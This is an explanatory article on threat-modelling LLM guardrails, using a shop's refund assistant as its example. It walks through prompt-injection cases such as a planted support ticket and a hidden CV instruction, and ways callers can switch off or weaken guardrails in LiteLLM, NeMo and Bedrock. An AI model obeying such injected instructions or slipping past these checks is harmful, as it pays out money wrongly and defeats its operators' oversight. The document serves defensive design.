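# Threat modelling for LLM guardrails: manipulated metadata and indirect prompt injection

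## What does a guardrail check, and what is a threat model of one?

A guardrail is a check outside a large language model (LLM) that can allow, block or alter the model's input, its output, or the calls it makes to other software. Developers add guardrails because training alone does not reliably keep a model from producing harmful text or leaking private data. The potential harm grew when developers began to build agents, programs in which a model calls software functions, known as tools, to search a database, send an email or move money.

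A guardrail checks text from other sources. It often also relies on request metadata, which is everything in a request besides the text: settings, headers, role labels, tags and claims about the user. An attacker may control either the text or the metadata. A threat model of a guardrail is a written account of who might try to defeat it, what they control, what they could damage, and which routes of attack remain open.

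The running example is a shop's support assistant. Customers write to it in a chat window on the shop's website. Their messages pass through a gateway, a server between applications and models that authenticates and routes requests and runs guardrails. The assistant reads customer tickets and help pages, and it can issue refunds. This design is ordinary. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* lists updating a customer record and handing a ticket to a human among typical tools, and gives a refund agent as an example.

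### Where the checks sit

The shop can check text at five places: the customer's message before it reaches the model, the tickets and help pages that a search returns, the refund order that the model proposes, the payment system's answer, and the reply to the customer. Vendors place their checks differently. Microsoft lists four "intervention points" for its Foundry platform: user input, tool call, tool response and output. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration*, part of the NeMo Guardrails toolkit manual, has a separate position for retrieved passages, and another for steering the conversation once the software has identified the user's intent. In Microsoft's scheme, the tool-response check can cover a help page that the assistant fetches with a tool, but a page that the shop's own code pastes into the prompt arrives as part of the input.

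Guardrails also differ in when they run. LiteLLM's *Guardrails* describes a gateway where a check can run before the model call, after it, or alongside it. If the check runs alongside the call, the gateway holds back the response until the check finishes. A logging mode records what the check would have blocked, without blocking anything. Running a check in parallel saves time, but the agent may call a tool before the check finishes. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* therefore recommends finishing the check first when the cost or risk of starting the main agent is too high.

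A guardrail can cover less of the route than developers expect. In Foundry, an agent's guardrail completely replaces the underlying model's guardrail. If the shop configures the agent's guardrail to look for violent content only in user input and output, Foundry does not scan tool calls and tool results for it, however strict the model's own settings are. OpenAI describes a similar limit in its software for building agents, which runs input guardrails only for the first agent in a chain and output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final answer. If the shop's assistant passes refund cases to a second, specialised agent, no input guardrail checks the handover. OpenAI therefore advises developers to put validation next to the tool that causes the side effect.

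*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, and eight ways of placing controls. A gateway can inspect only the tool requests that pass through it, so it misses cases where the agent's program starts a tool on its own machine or opens a network connection directly. Five of the 15 paths bypass every placement except the kernel, the core of the operating system. Monitoring in the kernel catches nearly every action but records no message content, so it could not tell a fair refund from a fraudulent one. The experiments confirmed the predicted outcomes for the kinds of action they tried, but their standard workload covered only four of the 15 paths. Much of the paper's account of which controls cover which paths therefore rests on analysis of the designs.

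### Kinds of check

The simplest guardrails are pattern rules. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes the two kinds that Amazon's cloud service offers: lists of words and phrases that must match exactly, and regular expressions, which describe the shape of a string such as a card number. These rules take little compute and give the same result every time. They work well on data with a fixed form but badly on hostile instructions, because the same instruction can be worded in endless ways, as David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, points out in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*.

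A trained classifier learns from labelled examples and returns a category or a score. *AgentTrust* (2026), a paper on a trust layer for agents' actions, describes two examples from Meta. Llama Guard is a seven-billion-parameter language model tuned to label prompts and responses against a list of safety categories, while the smaller Prompt Guard detects only prompt injection and jailbreaks. Classifiers handle new wordings better than word lists do, but they are less accurate on text unlike their training data, and simple evasions defeat some of them. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that older moderation services also have fixed categories and were not built for the long inputs that language models now receive.

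The third kind is a second language model that receives a policy in plain words. OpenAI's sample code puts one in front of a customer-support agent and instructs it to detect requests for help with mathematics homework. The checking model returns true or false, and if it returns true, the main agent never starts. Changing the policy means editing a sentence. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) compares several designs for keeping an agent within its intended job and settles on a language model as the input check. A fine-tuned classifier performed well on agents that its training data covered, and a hybrid of similarity search and a language model was more accurate but required maintaining both. However, the checking model receives the attacker's text in its own prompt, so an attacker can aim instructions at the checker as well.

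All three kinds mostly judge text, but the shop also needs to check what a tool call would do. A May paper on intercepting tool calls, also named *AgentTrust* (2026), gives the example of a command that deletes every file on a machine. Llama Guard's verdict depends on the words around the command and doesn't account for the deletion being irreversible. A refund order is even harder to judge, because the order number and amount look equally harmless whether or not the shop owes the money. A check has to consult the order record, or a person has to approve the payment. OpenAI's software can pause a run until someone approves the tool call.

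### One request, step by step

A signed-in customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. The chat page puts the message into a request. LiteLLM's sample request, for example, contains a key that identifies the sender, a model name, messages that each have a role label, and a list of guardrails to run. A caller, meaning the person or program that sends the request, might be able to switch a check off by changing that list.

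| Step | Text, and who wrote it | Metadata, and who set it | Position of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The message reaches the gateway | The complaint: the customer | Role label, order number and settings: the chat page, in the customer's browser. Login token: the shop | Input |
| 2. The application adds its instructions | The system prompt: the shop's developers | Choice of model, guardrail configuration: the shop's administrators | Input, if the check includes system text |
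| 3. A search returns background | Help page: shop staff. Older tickets about the same kettle: other customers | Page tags: staff. Ticket subjects and sender names: other customers | Retrieved passages |
| 4. The model proposes a refund | Order number and amount: the model, under the influence of all the text so far | Tool name, description and argument schema: the tool's developer | Tool call |
| 5. The payment system answers | Status message: the payment company. Reason for return: the customer, on an earlier form | Transaction number and status code: the payment company | Tool result |
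| 6. The reply goes out | The answer: the model | Role label and recipient: the shop's application | Output |

The shop's developers wrote the code that fills in the metadata in step 1, but it runs on the customer's computer, so a customer with modest skill can send any values. The shop can trust only the login token, and only if the gateway verifies it. The role labels matter too, since Microsoft reports that its guardrail checks work better when they can tell system, user and assistant text apart.

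In step 3, people outside the conversation contribute text to it. The customer with the broken kettle did not choose the old tickets and will probably never see them. The same thing happens on a smaller scale in step 5, where a result from a trusted payment company can include a sentence that a customer typed weeks ago.

### One channel for instructions and data

Before the model runs, the application joins the system prompt, the complaint, the help page and the old tickets into a single sequence of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. The model computes a likely next token from that sequence, adds it to the end, and repeats. According to NIST (2025), the US standards agency, many security weaknesses in LLM applications arise because instructions and data do not travel in separate channels, so an attacker can send instructions through a channel meant for data.

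SQL injection is a related flaw in older software. An attacker types a database command into a form field, and a careless program passes it to the database as part of a query. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the structure of the command separately from the values, so the database never interprets a value as a command. David C argues that language models allow no such fix, because nothing inside them corresponds to these two categories. Developers can mark a passage as data, or train a model to prioritise the developer's instructions. Both make an attack harder, but neither guarantees that the model won't follow instructions hidden in the data.

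David C therefore prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged component that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. The shop's assistant fits this description because it can pay out money and takes in text from people who cannot. The argument is about what a model can guarantee, so it still applies to a model that resists most attacks in practice.

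### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In a direct prompt injection, the caller types instructions meant to override the developer's. For example, a customer might tell the shop's assistant that the refund policy has changed and that it should pay at once.

In an indirect prompt injection, a third party places instructions in content that the model later reads. David C's example is a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the candidate. At the shop, someone could put an instruction for any model that processes it in a ticket about the kettle. When an honest customer complains about the same kettle weeks later, the search could return the planted ticket and add the instruction to the prompt.

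*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea and demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat and code-completion tools. It showed that invisible text on a web page could steer the chat assistant in the browser's sidebar. It also classified the delivery routes: an attacker can leave text where a search will find it, email it to an assistant that processes mail, or trick users into pasting it themselves. A short injection can also direct the model to fetch a longer one. The shop's ticket form combines the first two routes, since anyone can submit a ticket and the archive keeps it for later searches.

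Jailbreaking is an attempt to get around restrictions on what a model will produce. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) complained that people keep calling it "prompt injection". Maxime's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* repeats Willison's definitions, in which prompt injection requires an application that joins trusted and untrusted text, while jailbreaking targets the safety filters built into the model. Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, also faulted an earlier NIST report for classifying jailbreaking as prompt injection. The 2025 edition puts both under a broader heading, "direct prompting attack", when the attacker is the system's main user.

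The distinction between jailbreaking and injection affects what a guardrail can detect. When a customer jailbreaks the assistant by coaxing it into explaining how to make a weapon, a content filter has dangerous content to detect. But if the customer uses injection to get an undeserved refund, the whole exchange may contain nothing that the filter would flag. One message can also attempt both.

The security non-profit OWASP (2026) ranked prompt injection first in its 2026 list of risks to LLM applications, for the third year running. But it would not make the top ten by recorded incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer clean exploits reach public databases. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if attackers seldom tried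 it. The ranking is better evidence of what practitioners worry about than of how often the attack succeeds.

### The parts of a threat model

A threat model begins with *assets*, the things worth protecting. The shop's assets are its refund money, the personal data in its tickets, the correctness of its answers, and the availability of its service. NIST's list of attackers' aims can help identify assets: breaking availability, making the system work against its purpose, extracting private information, and enabling misuse that the owner has tried to prevent.

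The threat model next describes the *attackers and their access*. It specifies what each attacker can read, write and repeat, and how much each knows about the system, which can range from nothing to the model's full internal parameters.

A *trust boundary* is a point where data passes from a party with less authority to a component that acts with more. The shop has an obvious one between the browser and the gateway, and another where old tickets enter the prompt. The boundary between the model and the refund tool is easier to miss because the shop owns both sides. But a customer's words may have influenced the refund order, and the tool pays out with the shop's authority.

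The *attack surface* is the set of places where an attacker can supply data or commands. Here it includes the message box, the fields around the message, the ticket form, and any tool description from an outside supplier. Systematic methods for listing these places matter more as the number of tools grows.

*Controls* are the measures against an attack, such as guardrails, a cap on refunds, or a rule that a person must approve large ones. Each control rests on *assumptions*, and a threat model should state them. A refund check at the gateway assumes that every refund passes through the gateway. A decision to leave help pages unscanned assumes that only staff can edit them. Such assumptions can fail unnoticed when a colleague adds a comment section to the help pages or connects a new tool without routing it through the gateway. Toyoda and colleagues built their framework so that developers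 could measure whether assumptions like the first one hold.

A *residual gap* is a known way to cause harm that the controls leave open and that the shop has either accepted or not yet closed. Suppose the assistant may refund up to £30 without approval. Someone who gets an injection past the filters can then obtain £30, perhaps many times over, so the threat model should record that amount and whether anything limits repeat refunds. OWASP advises designers to assume that the model's instruction boundary will eventually fail. To estimate the damage, David C proposes asking what would happen if the attacker had direct access to the tools. If the result would be intolerable, an LLM may be the wrong component for the job.

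### The caller and the third party

A threat model should treat two attackers separately because their access differs so much. The first is the caller, who has what NIST terms "query access". A hostile customer, for example, can write the message, alter the metadata around it, read the reply and try again. Some services also give an attacker more control by letting callers adjust how the model generates text, or more information by returning the probabilities behind its choices.

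The third party has "resource control", the ability to change documents or web pages that the model will take in. A third party who plants a ticket cannot set a role label on the request, choose a guardrail or present a login token. The ticket has to turn up in a search, at a time they do not choose, and they may never learn what the model did with it. But the planted text may meet fewer checks, as Greshake and colleagues observed in 2023 that some systems did not apply their input filters to retrieved content. It also takes effect during somebody else's session, so the assistant may have access to that customer's data and permissions when it acts.

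A defence against one attacker may therefore do nothing to stop the other. If the gateway ignores settings sent from the browser, the hostile customer loses one route, but the planted ticket is unaffected. Scanning every retrieved ticket gives little protection against a caller who can turn the scan off. The same person can also act as both attackers, by filing a ticket and later opening a chat worded so that the search finds it, so it is safer to organise the threat model by access than by type of person.

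David C quotes a rule from an online discussion that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. This rule covers both attackers. A customer may request a refund but not grant one, so an assistant that has just read a customer's message could prepare the refund, but something other than the model would have to release the money.

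## How can a caller stop a check from running?

Some guardrail software lets callers choose in the request which checks to run. This is harmless when the developer's own server writes the request, but not when the customer's browser does.

### Selecting guardrails in LiteLLM

The administrator of a LiteLLM gateway defines each guardrail in a configuration file on the server. Callers can then name the guardrails they want to run in the `guardrails` field of a request. The administrator can also attach guardrails to a caller's key or team, or set `default_on`, which makes a guardrail run on every request. `default_on` is off by default, so if the administrator defines an injection check without attaching it or setting `default_on`, the check runs only when a caller requests it. NeuralTrust, a security company whose product plugs into LiteLLM, tells customers not to rely on per-request opt-in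 as an access control.

With `default_on` set, LiteLLM runs the guardrail even if the caller names a different one or sends an empty list. But in its older documentation, LiteLLM's *[Beta] Guardrails*, a caller could switch any guardrail on or off for a single request by setting its name to true or false in the request's metadata. The examples there use GPT-3.5 Turbo, and one switches off a prompt-injection check that the administrator had set to run by default.

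Administrators could prevent this by setting a team's `modify_guardrails` permission to false, which made LiteLLM return a "forbidden" error when the team tried to switch a guardrail off. The current documentation lists the permission as a paid feature and still uses the metadata switch as its example. Its section on `default_on` says that callers cannot avoid a default guardrail by naming another one or sending an empty list, but does not mention the metadata switch. Anyone who relies on `default_on` should therefore test whether the switch still works on their own gateway.

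A caller may also be able to make a check less sensitive without stopping it. In LiteLLM's paid edition, a request can include extra parameters for a guardrail, and LiteLLM's example passes a "success threshold" of 0.9 to a guardrail from the company Aporia. Whether a higher threshold makes a check stricter depends on what it measures. For Presidio, which detects personal data, the threshold is the minimum confidence at which a detection counts, so raising it would let more personal data through. LiteLLM's sample configuration sets Presidio's thresholds on the server, at 0.8 for card numbers and 0.6 for email addresses.

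The paid edition can also choose a guardrail's mode from the User-Agent header, a line of text in which client software identifies itself. LiteLLM suggests using this to check messages from a chat interface before the model call, but only mask personal data in the logs for Claude's command-line tool. The client writes the header, and the gateway cannot verify it. Under that setup, a customer whose program claimed to be the command-line tool could send messages to the model without a prior check. By default, if a logging-only scan finds something in the request that it would have blocked, LiteLLM skips the scan of the response, so the log would contain a verdict only on the request.

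One of LiteLLM's sample configurations reverses this arrangement, applying blocking checks to the named tool and logging-only checks to all other clients. An unrecognised client then avoids blocking without having to impersonate another client. Blocking by default is safer, but a caller can get around either version by sending a false header.

Another setting, `stream_scope`, lets an administrator limit a guardrail to streamed responses, which arrive in pieces as the model generates them, or to complete responses. The default covers both. The caller chooses which form to request, so if the shop limited its output check to complete responses, a customer could avoid the check by asking for a stream. If LiteLLM finds an invalid value for this setting at start-up, it logs a warning and runs the guardrail on both forms.

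Streaming weakens output checks even when they run. NeuralTrust explains that LiteLLM checks the assembled response after sending it in pieces, so the customer has read the text by the time the check rejects it. The shop could turn streaming off wherever the output check matters. It could also hold back the pieces until the check finishes, but then the customer would wait longer for the first words.

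Other fields give callers information about the checks. A LiteLLM caller can ask for a record of which guardrails ran and the results, though LiteLLM redacts the matched words. A caller can also supply a mock response, which lets the guardrails run without a model call. Developers use both for testing, but an attacker could use them to try many wordings cheaply.

### Selecting rails in NeMo Guardrails

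NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails calls its checks rails and sorts them into six categories: input, output, dialog, retrieval, tool input and tool output. According to NVIDIA's *Generation Options Reference*, all six are active by default, but a developer can change that for a single call with the `rails` option. The developer can pass a dictionary that sets specific categories to false, which leaves the others on, or a list of the categories to run, which disables the rest.

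The list form can cause mistakes even without an attacker. Suppose a developer at the shop lists "input" and "output" just to make sure that those two checks run. The result depends on which of the toolkit's two engines handles the call. LLMRails, the engine that supports dialog rails, does not call the main model when the dialog category is missing. It returns the supplied message unchanged, so the developer would notice the mistake at once. IORails, which runs only input, output and tool rails, still calls the model and returns its answer, but does not check tool calls or tool results.

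The engines also treat lists of individual rails differently. If a call names one input rail, IORails runs only that rail, while LLMRails runs all the input rails because it treats any non-empty list as "on". A test on one engine therefore doesn't show what the same options would do on the other.

These options are more dangerous when the toolkit runs as a server. NVIDIA's *NeMo Guardrails Library API Server Endpoints Reference* documents a chat endpoint that accepts `rails` settings in the request body, and one sample request turns off the output and dialog rails. The caller can also choose a guardrail configuration by giving its name as the `config_id`, or give several names to combine configurations. If the caller names none, the server uses its default. Another endpoint lists the available configurations. If the shop kept a strict configuration for customers and a loose one for staff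 tests on the same server, a customer who could reach that server directly could look up the loose one and request it.

### Who should choose the check

Exposing any of these fields to untrusted callers is the same design error, because it lets callers decide how their own input is checked. An attacker then doesn't need to disguise the text or understand how the classifier works.

Developers have good reasons to want the fields. Some need only part of the toolkit, for example to check an answer that another system produced. Others want to save time and money. In NVIDIA's worked example, a simple greeting triggered five model calls when every rail was active. The calls took 3.54 seconds and used 1,621 tokens.

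A gateway that serves several applications also needs different checks for different traffic. LiteLLM describes a company that runs one model on its own machines, uses another from an outside provider, and wants to remove personal data only from messages to the outside one. False positives are another reason to vary the checks. LiteLLM warns that a strict injection filter can block harmless messages from Claude's desktop application because of the long system prompt the application sends with every request.

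In all these cases the choice is made by a developer or administrator, who has no interest in defeating the check. NVIDIA also recommends separate validation functions that run the input and output rails without generating an answer. Developers who use them have less need to switch rails off in ordinary calls.

### Binding the policy to the key

The shop can keep this flexibility by moving the choice to its own server. The browser sends only the customer's text and a login token. The shop's application verifies the token, builds a new request and sends it with a gateway key that the browser never receives. The gateway then looks up the guardrails for that key.

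In LiteLLM's *[Beta] Guardrail Policies*, an administrator groups guardrails into a policy and attaches it to all requests, or to particular teams, keys, models or tags. Attaching a policy to a team or key requires the paid edition. If several attachments match a request, LiteLLM applies all of their policies. A caller can also name policies in the request body, but LiteLLM runs those after the ones the administrator attached.

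Fallback policies don't add up in this way. An administrator can mark an attachment as a default, and LiteLLM then skips it whenever a non-default attachment matches the request and its policy applies. In LiteLLM's example, a tag replaces a standard guardrail with a strict one. If the administrator attached a looser policy to the tag instead, anyone who obtained the tag would bypass the standard guardrail. LiteLLM reads policy tags from the key and team records, so the administrator has to control who can edit those records.

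A caller can also put tags in the request itself. LiteLLM's *Reject Client-Side Metadata Tags* describes a server setting that rejects any request with caller-supplied tags, so that tags come only from the key. LiteLLM presents the setting as protection for budgets and routing. It is off by default and does not check other metadata fields, so it would not block an attempt to switch off a guardrail through them.

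Callers can safely have some choice if they can only add checks. Suppose R is the set of guardrails that the server requires for a key, P is the set that the key may request as extras, and C is the set that the caller asks for. The gateway should run

R ∪ (C ∩ P),

which means everything required, plus any requested extras that the key permits. Whatever the caller puts in C, the result always contains R. Sarattha's *Guardrails*, the documentation of a small open-source project, describes a scheme along these lines. Each key has mandatory guardrails that clients cannot disable, optional ones that they may request, and forbidden ones.

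The same rule works for a threshold if the server knows which direction is stricter. It does not work for a configuration name or a User-Agent header, because neither has a stricter direction, so the server should ignore what the caller sends there. For the shop, the rules would look like this:

| Field that a customer might send | What the shop's server should do |
|---|---|
| List of guardrails | Add permitted extras to the required set and ignore omissions |
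| Threshold | Accept it only if it is stricter than the server's own value |
| NeMo `rails` option | Remove it, and set the option in the application's code |
| Configuration name | Remove it, and derive the configuration from the key |
| User-Agent header | Record it, but never use it to choose a mode |
| Request for streaming | Accept it only where the output check also covers streams |
| Metadata tags | Reject them, and take tags from the key |

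The shop also needs to confirm that the policy takes effect. LiteLLM's response headers list the guardrails that ran and the reason each policy matched, and an administrator can query the gateway to see which guardrails would apply to a given team, key, model or tag. Since version 1.111.0, LiteLLM has also rejected unknown guardrail names when someone adds them to a key or team. This catches misspelled names, which could otherwise leave a key's policy pointing at a guardrail that does not exist.

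### Checks that never run

A request can also miss a check because of the endpoint it uses. A gateway has separate endpoints for chat, embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), images, audio and other uses, each with its own message format. LiteLLM's developer documentation shows a separate handler class for each endpoint, which finds the text in a request or response and passes it to the guardrail. If an endpoint has no working handler, its requests may still reach a model, but the guardrail doesn't process the text.

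The largest exception in LiteLLM is the pass-through endpoint, which forwards a request to an outside service in that service's own format. LiteLLM's *Guardrails on Pass-Through Endpoints* explains that no guardrails run on such an endpoint unless an administrator enables them for it. The promise that a `default_on` guardrail runs on every request therefore doesn't hold for these endpoints.

An administrator who enables guardrails on such an endpoint can still leave part of the request unchecked, because LiteLLM lets administrators limit a check to named fields. LiteLLM's example is a reranking service, which sorts a set of documents by their relevance to a search query. If the shop's administrator selected only the query field, the guardrail would check the customer's search but none of the old tickets sent with it. If no fields are selected, the guardrail receives the whole request.

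Vendors publish lists that help find these gaps. Portkey's *Supported Endpoints & Capabilities* shows which endpoints its gateway's guardrails cover, and whether they check input, output or both. Embeddings, for example, have only an input check, because the model returns no text. NeuralTrust says that its LiteLLM guardrail runs on chat-style requests, and that embedding, image and audio routes need separate handling. The guardrail also cannot inspect calls that an application makes directly to a model provider. The shop should close routes it doesn't use and allow its applications to reach providers only through the gateway.

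Even on a covered route, the output rails in NeMo Guardrails check only the final answer, whichever of the two engines is used. The model's reasoning bypasses them, so if the shop's application shows or stores that reasoning, it does so without an output check.

A programming mistake can have the same effect as a missing route. VulDB's *litellm <= 1.82.5 Incorrect Authorization (CWE-863)* (2026), a user's report that the vulnerability database accepted in June, describes two LiteLLM guardrails that never examined ordinary chat requests. One was meant to look for banned keywords and the other to send text to Microsoft's Azure content-safety service. Both scanned a request only if its call type was "completion", but the gateway labelled ordinary chat requests "acompletion", so both exited without scanning them.

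The caller could get past these checks without manipulating anything. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-12797*, an entry for the same flaw, notes that administrators would believe their blocklist and content-safety checks were active while no validation ran. Red Hat gave the flaw a preliminary severity of 4.3 out of 10 because it does not let an attacker run code or extract data. That score describes the effect on the gateway, but the blocklist gave no protection to a company that relied on it to keep certain requests away from a model.

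The guardrails were installed and enabled, so the configuration gave no sign of the problem. Sending a banned word through the normal chat endpoint would have revealed it in one attempt. The shop should run this test on every route, with and without streaming, and repeat it after each upgrade.

### Failing open and failing closed

A guardrail's server may crash or time out while handling a request, or the guardrail may return something that isn't a usable decision. A gateway that *fails closed* then blocks the request, while one that *fails open* lets it through unchecked.

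LiteLLM's *[BETA] Generic Guardrail API*, which explains how to connect an outside guardrail service, describes two settings for handling failures of that service. `unreachable_fallback` applies when the gateway cannot reach the service, including timeouts and certain errors from servers in between. `fail_on_error` covers any error, including a reply that LiteLLM cannot read. Both fail closed by default. If an administrator sets `fail_on_error` to false, a valid decision to block still blocks, but after any error the request proceeds without the guardrail. LiteLLM calls this "a complete bypass on failure" and logs each occurrence at its critical level.

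Failing open can give a caller an indirect way to stop a check. A customer cannot change the server's setting, but might be able to overload the guardrail service or send so much text that the check times out. Timeouts can also occur without an attacker. NeuralTrust notes that agent programs resend the whole conversation on every turn, often hundreds of kilobytes, and advises customers to measure delays on realistic transcripts. It also recommends an alert on the log line that records uninspected traffic, because otherwise nobody will notice that the controls are down.

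Failing closed also has a drawback, since an attacker who can overload the guardrail can stop the assistant from working for everyone. If an output check fails closed, the gateway discards an answer that the model has already produced. Retries help with brief faults. LiteLLM allows up to five, each with the full time limit, so with a five-second limit and one retry, a customer may wait ten seconds. Retries only make sense if the guardrail can safely process the same text twice.

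The shop can set a different rule for each kind of request when the guardrail is down. The assistant could still answer questions about opening hours with its tools disconnected, while refund requests wait for a person. That keeps part of the service running without letting an unchecked message lead to a payment.

Failing open is worse when the faulty component decides who the caller is. STAR Labs' *Race Against The Patch* (2026) found such a case in LiteLLM 1.82.3, which let an administrator choose to keep accepting requests while the gateway's database was unavailable. With that option on, the error-handling code gave the caller the identity of the gateway's administrator. It also treated any error from the database library as a lost connection. A caller could therefore get more power than a successful login would have given them.

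A similar mistake affected LiteLLM's support for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools. According to the bug database DepScope, when LiteLLM failed to validate a caller's key, a fallback could replace the failed result with an empty identity and let the session continue. The caller could then list and use connected tools without a valid key. LiteLLM fixed the flaw in version 1.84.0. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* reported that attackers were exploiting the flaw by September 2026. When an identity check fails, the safe response is to reject the caller, or at most to give them an anonymous visitor's access.

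### Flaws in the gateway itself

Binding guardrails to a key on the server works only if callers cannot change what the server has stored. Several LiteLLM flaws in 2026 let callers do so. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes three that together let an ordinary user become an administrator and run code on the gateway, and rates their combined severity 9.9 out of 10.

The first two flaws arose because the gateway let callers set fields that controlled their own access, without checking the values. A LiteLLM key can have a list of permitted routes, which is meant to restrict what the key can do. One part of the code also treated the list as a grant of access, and ordinary users could write the list when they created a key, so they could create keys with more access than their own role allowed (CVE-2026-47101). The second flaw was in the function for updating a user's record. It checked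 that users were editing their own record, but not which fields they changed, so they could change their own role (CVE-2026-47102).

The third flaw was in LiteLLM's custom guardrails, which administrators write in Python and the gateway runs. The gateway ran this code in a restricted environment, but the code could still reach dangerous functions (CVE-2026-40217). BerriAI, the company that develops LiteLLM, added administrator checks in February and later replaced its own restrictions with an established library for limiting Python code. Version 1.83.14, released on 25 April, was the first to fix all three flaws. Obsidian traces all three to the same assumption, that an earlier layer had already done the checking, and recommends that every endpoint verify for itself that the caller may perform the action.

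Security organisations disagree about how serious a flaw in LiteLLM's custom guardrails is. GitLab's *CVE-2026-59821* (2026) describes how, before version 1.82.0, LiteLLM applied safety checks to guardrail code on its test endpoint but not when someone saved a guardrail for real use. GitLab rates the flaw 4.7 out of 10. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-59821* rates it 7.2, because a successful attacker gains full control of the gateway process and any secrets it can access. Both organisations agree that an attacker normally needs administrator rights first.

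That condition offers less protection than it appears to. In *Off Guard*, Shriki (2026) scanned roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet for the security company Wiz and found that 9.6% accepted a default master key or required no authentication. According to GitLab's entry, callers may count as administrators when a gateway has no master key. Almost anyone could therefore exploit an administrator-only flaw on the 9.6%. The scan did not cover gateways on private networks, which may be better or worse protected.

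Guardrails on a gateway cannot protect against someone who controls the gateway. Obsidian showed this with Claude Code, a programming agent, connected through a compromised LiteLLM server. Obsidian installed a callback, which is code that LiteLLM runs on every request but does not display in its administration pages. The callback replaced the model's response with a tool call that Obsidian had chosen, and altered the input to the agent's own safety check so that the call appeared acceptable. Obsidian therefore advises companies to treat the administrator role as equivalent to access to the machine, and to inspect callbacks and installed code as well as the list of guardrails.

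Other flaws gave callers control in different ways. DepScope lists one that let any logged-in user change the gateway's configuration, because the endpoint did not check for the administrator role. LiteLLM fixed this in version 1.83.0, but *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool* (Palmer, 2026) still reported a warning about it in October. Another flaw involved request metadata. LiteLLM worked out which route to authorise partly from the Host header, which the caller writes, so under some conditions it could authorise one route and then run another. LiteLLM fixed this in version 1.84.0, and many deployments were already safe because a server in front of the gateway checked the header.

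Upgrading is necessary but carries its own risk. On 21 October 2026, LiteLLM's release system published version 1.107.0, which contained malware for stealing credentials. LiteLLM withdrew it and later changed how it signs releases. On 6 December, OffSeq's *Threat Radar* (2026), an online list of security threats, listed a critical flaw that lets someone without a login read files on an unpatched gateway.

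The shop's threat model should therefore record the gateway's version, who can administer it and who is responsible for applying fixes. The refund limit belongs in the payment system, under separate credentials, so that someone who takes over the gateway cannot raise it.

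## How do labels in a request decide which text is examined?

A guardrail that runs on every request may still examine only part of each one, because developers often label which text to check or which to exempt. A customer who can get their words under an exempt label can avoid the check without switching the guardrail off.

### Why developers exempt text

Chat applications resend the whole conversation with each message, so a developer who checks everything pays repeatedly to check the same words. AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content*, part of the manual for Amazon's Bedrock service, recommends checking less text to save time and money. It suggests that developers might skip the system prompt, earlier turns that the guardrail may already have checked, and search results from trusted documentation.

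The system prompt can also set off false alarms. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* gives the example of a bank whose system prompt tells the model that it is a polite banking assistant. An attacker might tell the model that it is a chemistry expert. Both assign the model a role, so a filter can't identify the legitimate one from the wording alone. If the shop's injection filter treated the system prompt as customer text, it might block every conversation.

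Skipping the system prompt is therefore sensible if the shop's developers wrote all of it. Earlier turns are safe to skip only if nobody has changed them since the last check, and search results are safe to skip only if outsiders cannot write to the documents.

### Bedrock's input tags

A developer who calls a model through Bedrock's InvokeModel function can mark part of the prompt for checking by putting it between opening and closing tags, like those in a web page. Each tag consists of a prefix reserved by Bedrock and a suffix of 1 to 20 letters and digits. The developer also sends the suffix in a separate field, `tagSuffix`, which the guardrail uses to find the tags. A prompt can contain several tagged passages, but not one inside another.

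The guardrail examines only the tagged passages. If a prompt has no tags, most filters examine all of it, but the prompt-attack filter, which looks for jailbreaks and injections, examines none of it. A developer who forgot the tags could easily miss the mistake, because a test with an abusive message would still trigger the insult filter while injections passed unchecked.

A fixed suffix creates a different weakness. If the shop used the same suffix in every request, a customer who learned it could type the closing tag partway through a message, much as an attacker using SQL injection types the characters that mark a boundary. The guardrail would stop checking the message at that tag, but the model would still receive all of it. AWS warns of this attack and advises developers to generate a new random suffix for every request.

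Bedrock's Converse function avoids this flaw. As AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* explains, the developer puts the text to be checked in a `guardContent` block. Because this block is a separate field of the request, a customer who supplies only text cannot close it by typing. However, if any message contains such a block, the guardrail skips all message content outside these blocks, so a developer who wraps only the newest message leaves the earlier ones unchecked. The guardrail also ignores the system prompt unless the prompt has its own `guardContent` block.

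AWS writes that the guardrail skips unwrapped text entirely, but also that a banned-word filter still examines it. Anyone who relies on either behaviour should test it.

The guardrail attached to a Converse call also never examines tool results, tool definitions or the arguments that the model writes for a tool call. If the shop's assistant fetches old tickets with a tool, no label will make that guardrail examine them. The shop has to send the tickets to Bedrock's separate ApplyGuardrail function before the model reads them.

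### Guessing or learning the suffix

If upper and lower case count as different, each character of a suffix has 62 possible values: 26 small letters, 26 capitals and 10 digits. A 20-character suffix then has

62²⁰ ≈ 7 × 10³⁵

possible values, and a one-character suffix has 62. If case did not count, the longer suffix would still have 36²⁰, or about 10³¹.

A one-character suffix is weak even if the shop changes it for every request. A customer who makes one guess per request has a 1 in 62 chance each time, so the chance of at least one success in *n* requests is 1 − (61/62)ⁿ, which passes one half at the 43rd request. Eight random characters give about 2 × 10¹⁴ values, so a developer doesn't need the full 20 to make guessing hopeless.

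These figures apply only if the attacker has to guess the suffix. If the shop reuses a 20-character suffix and that suffix appears in a log, a public code repository or the script that runs in the customer's browser, its length gives no protection.

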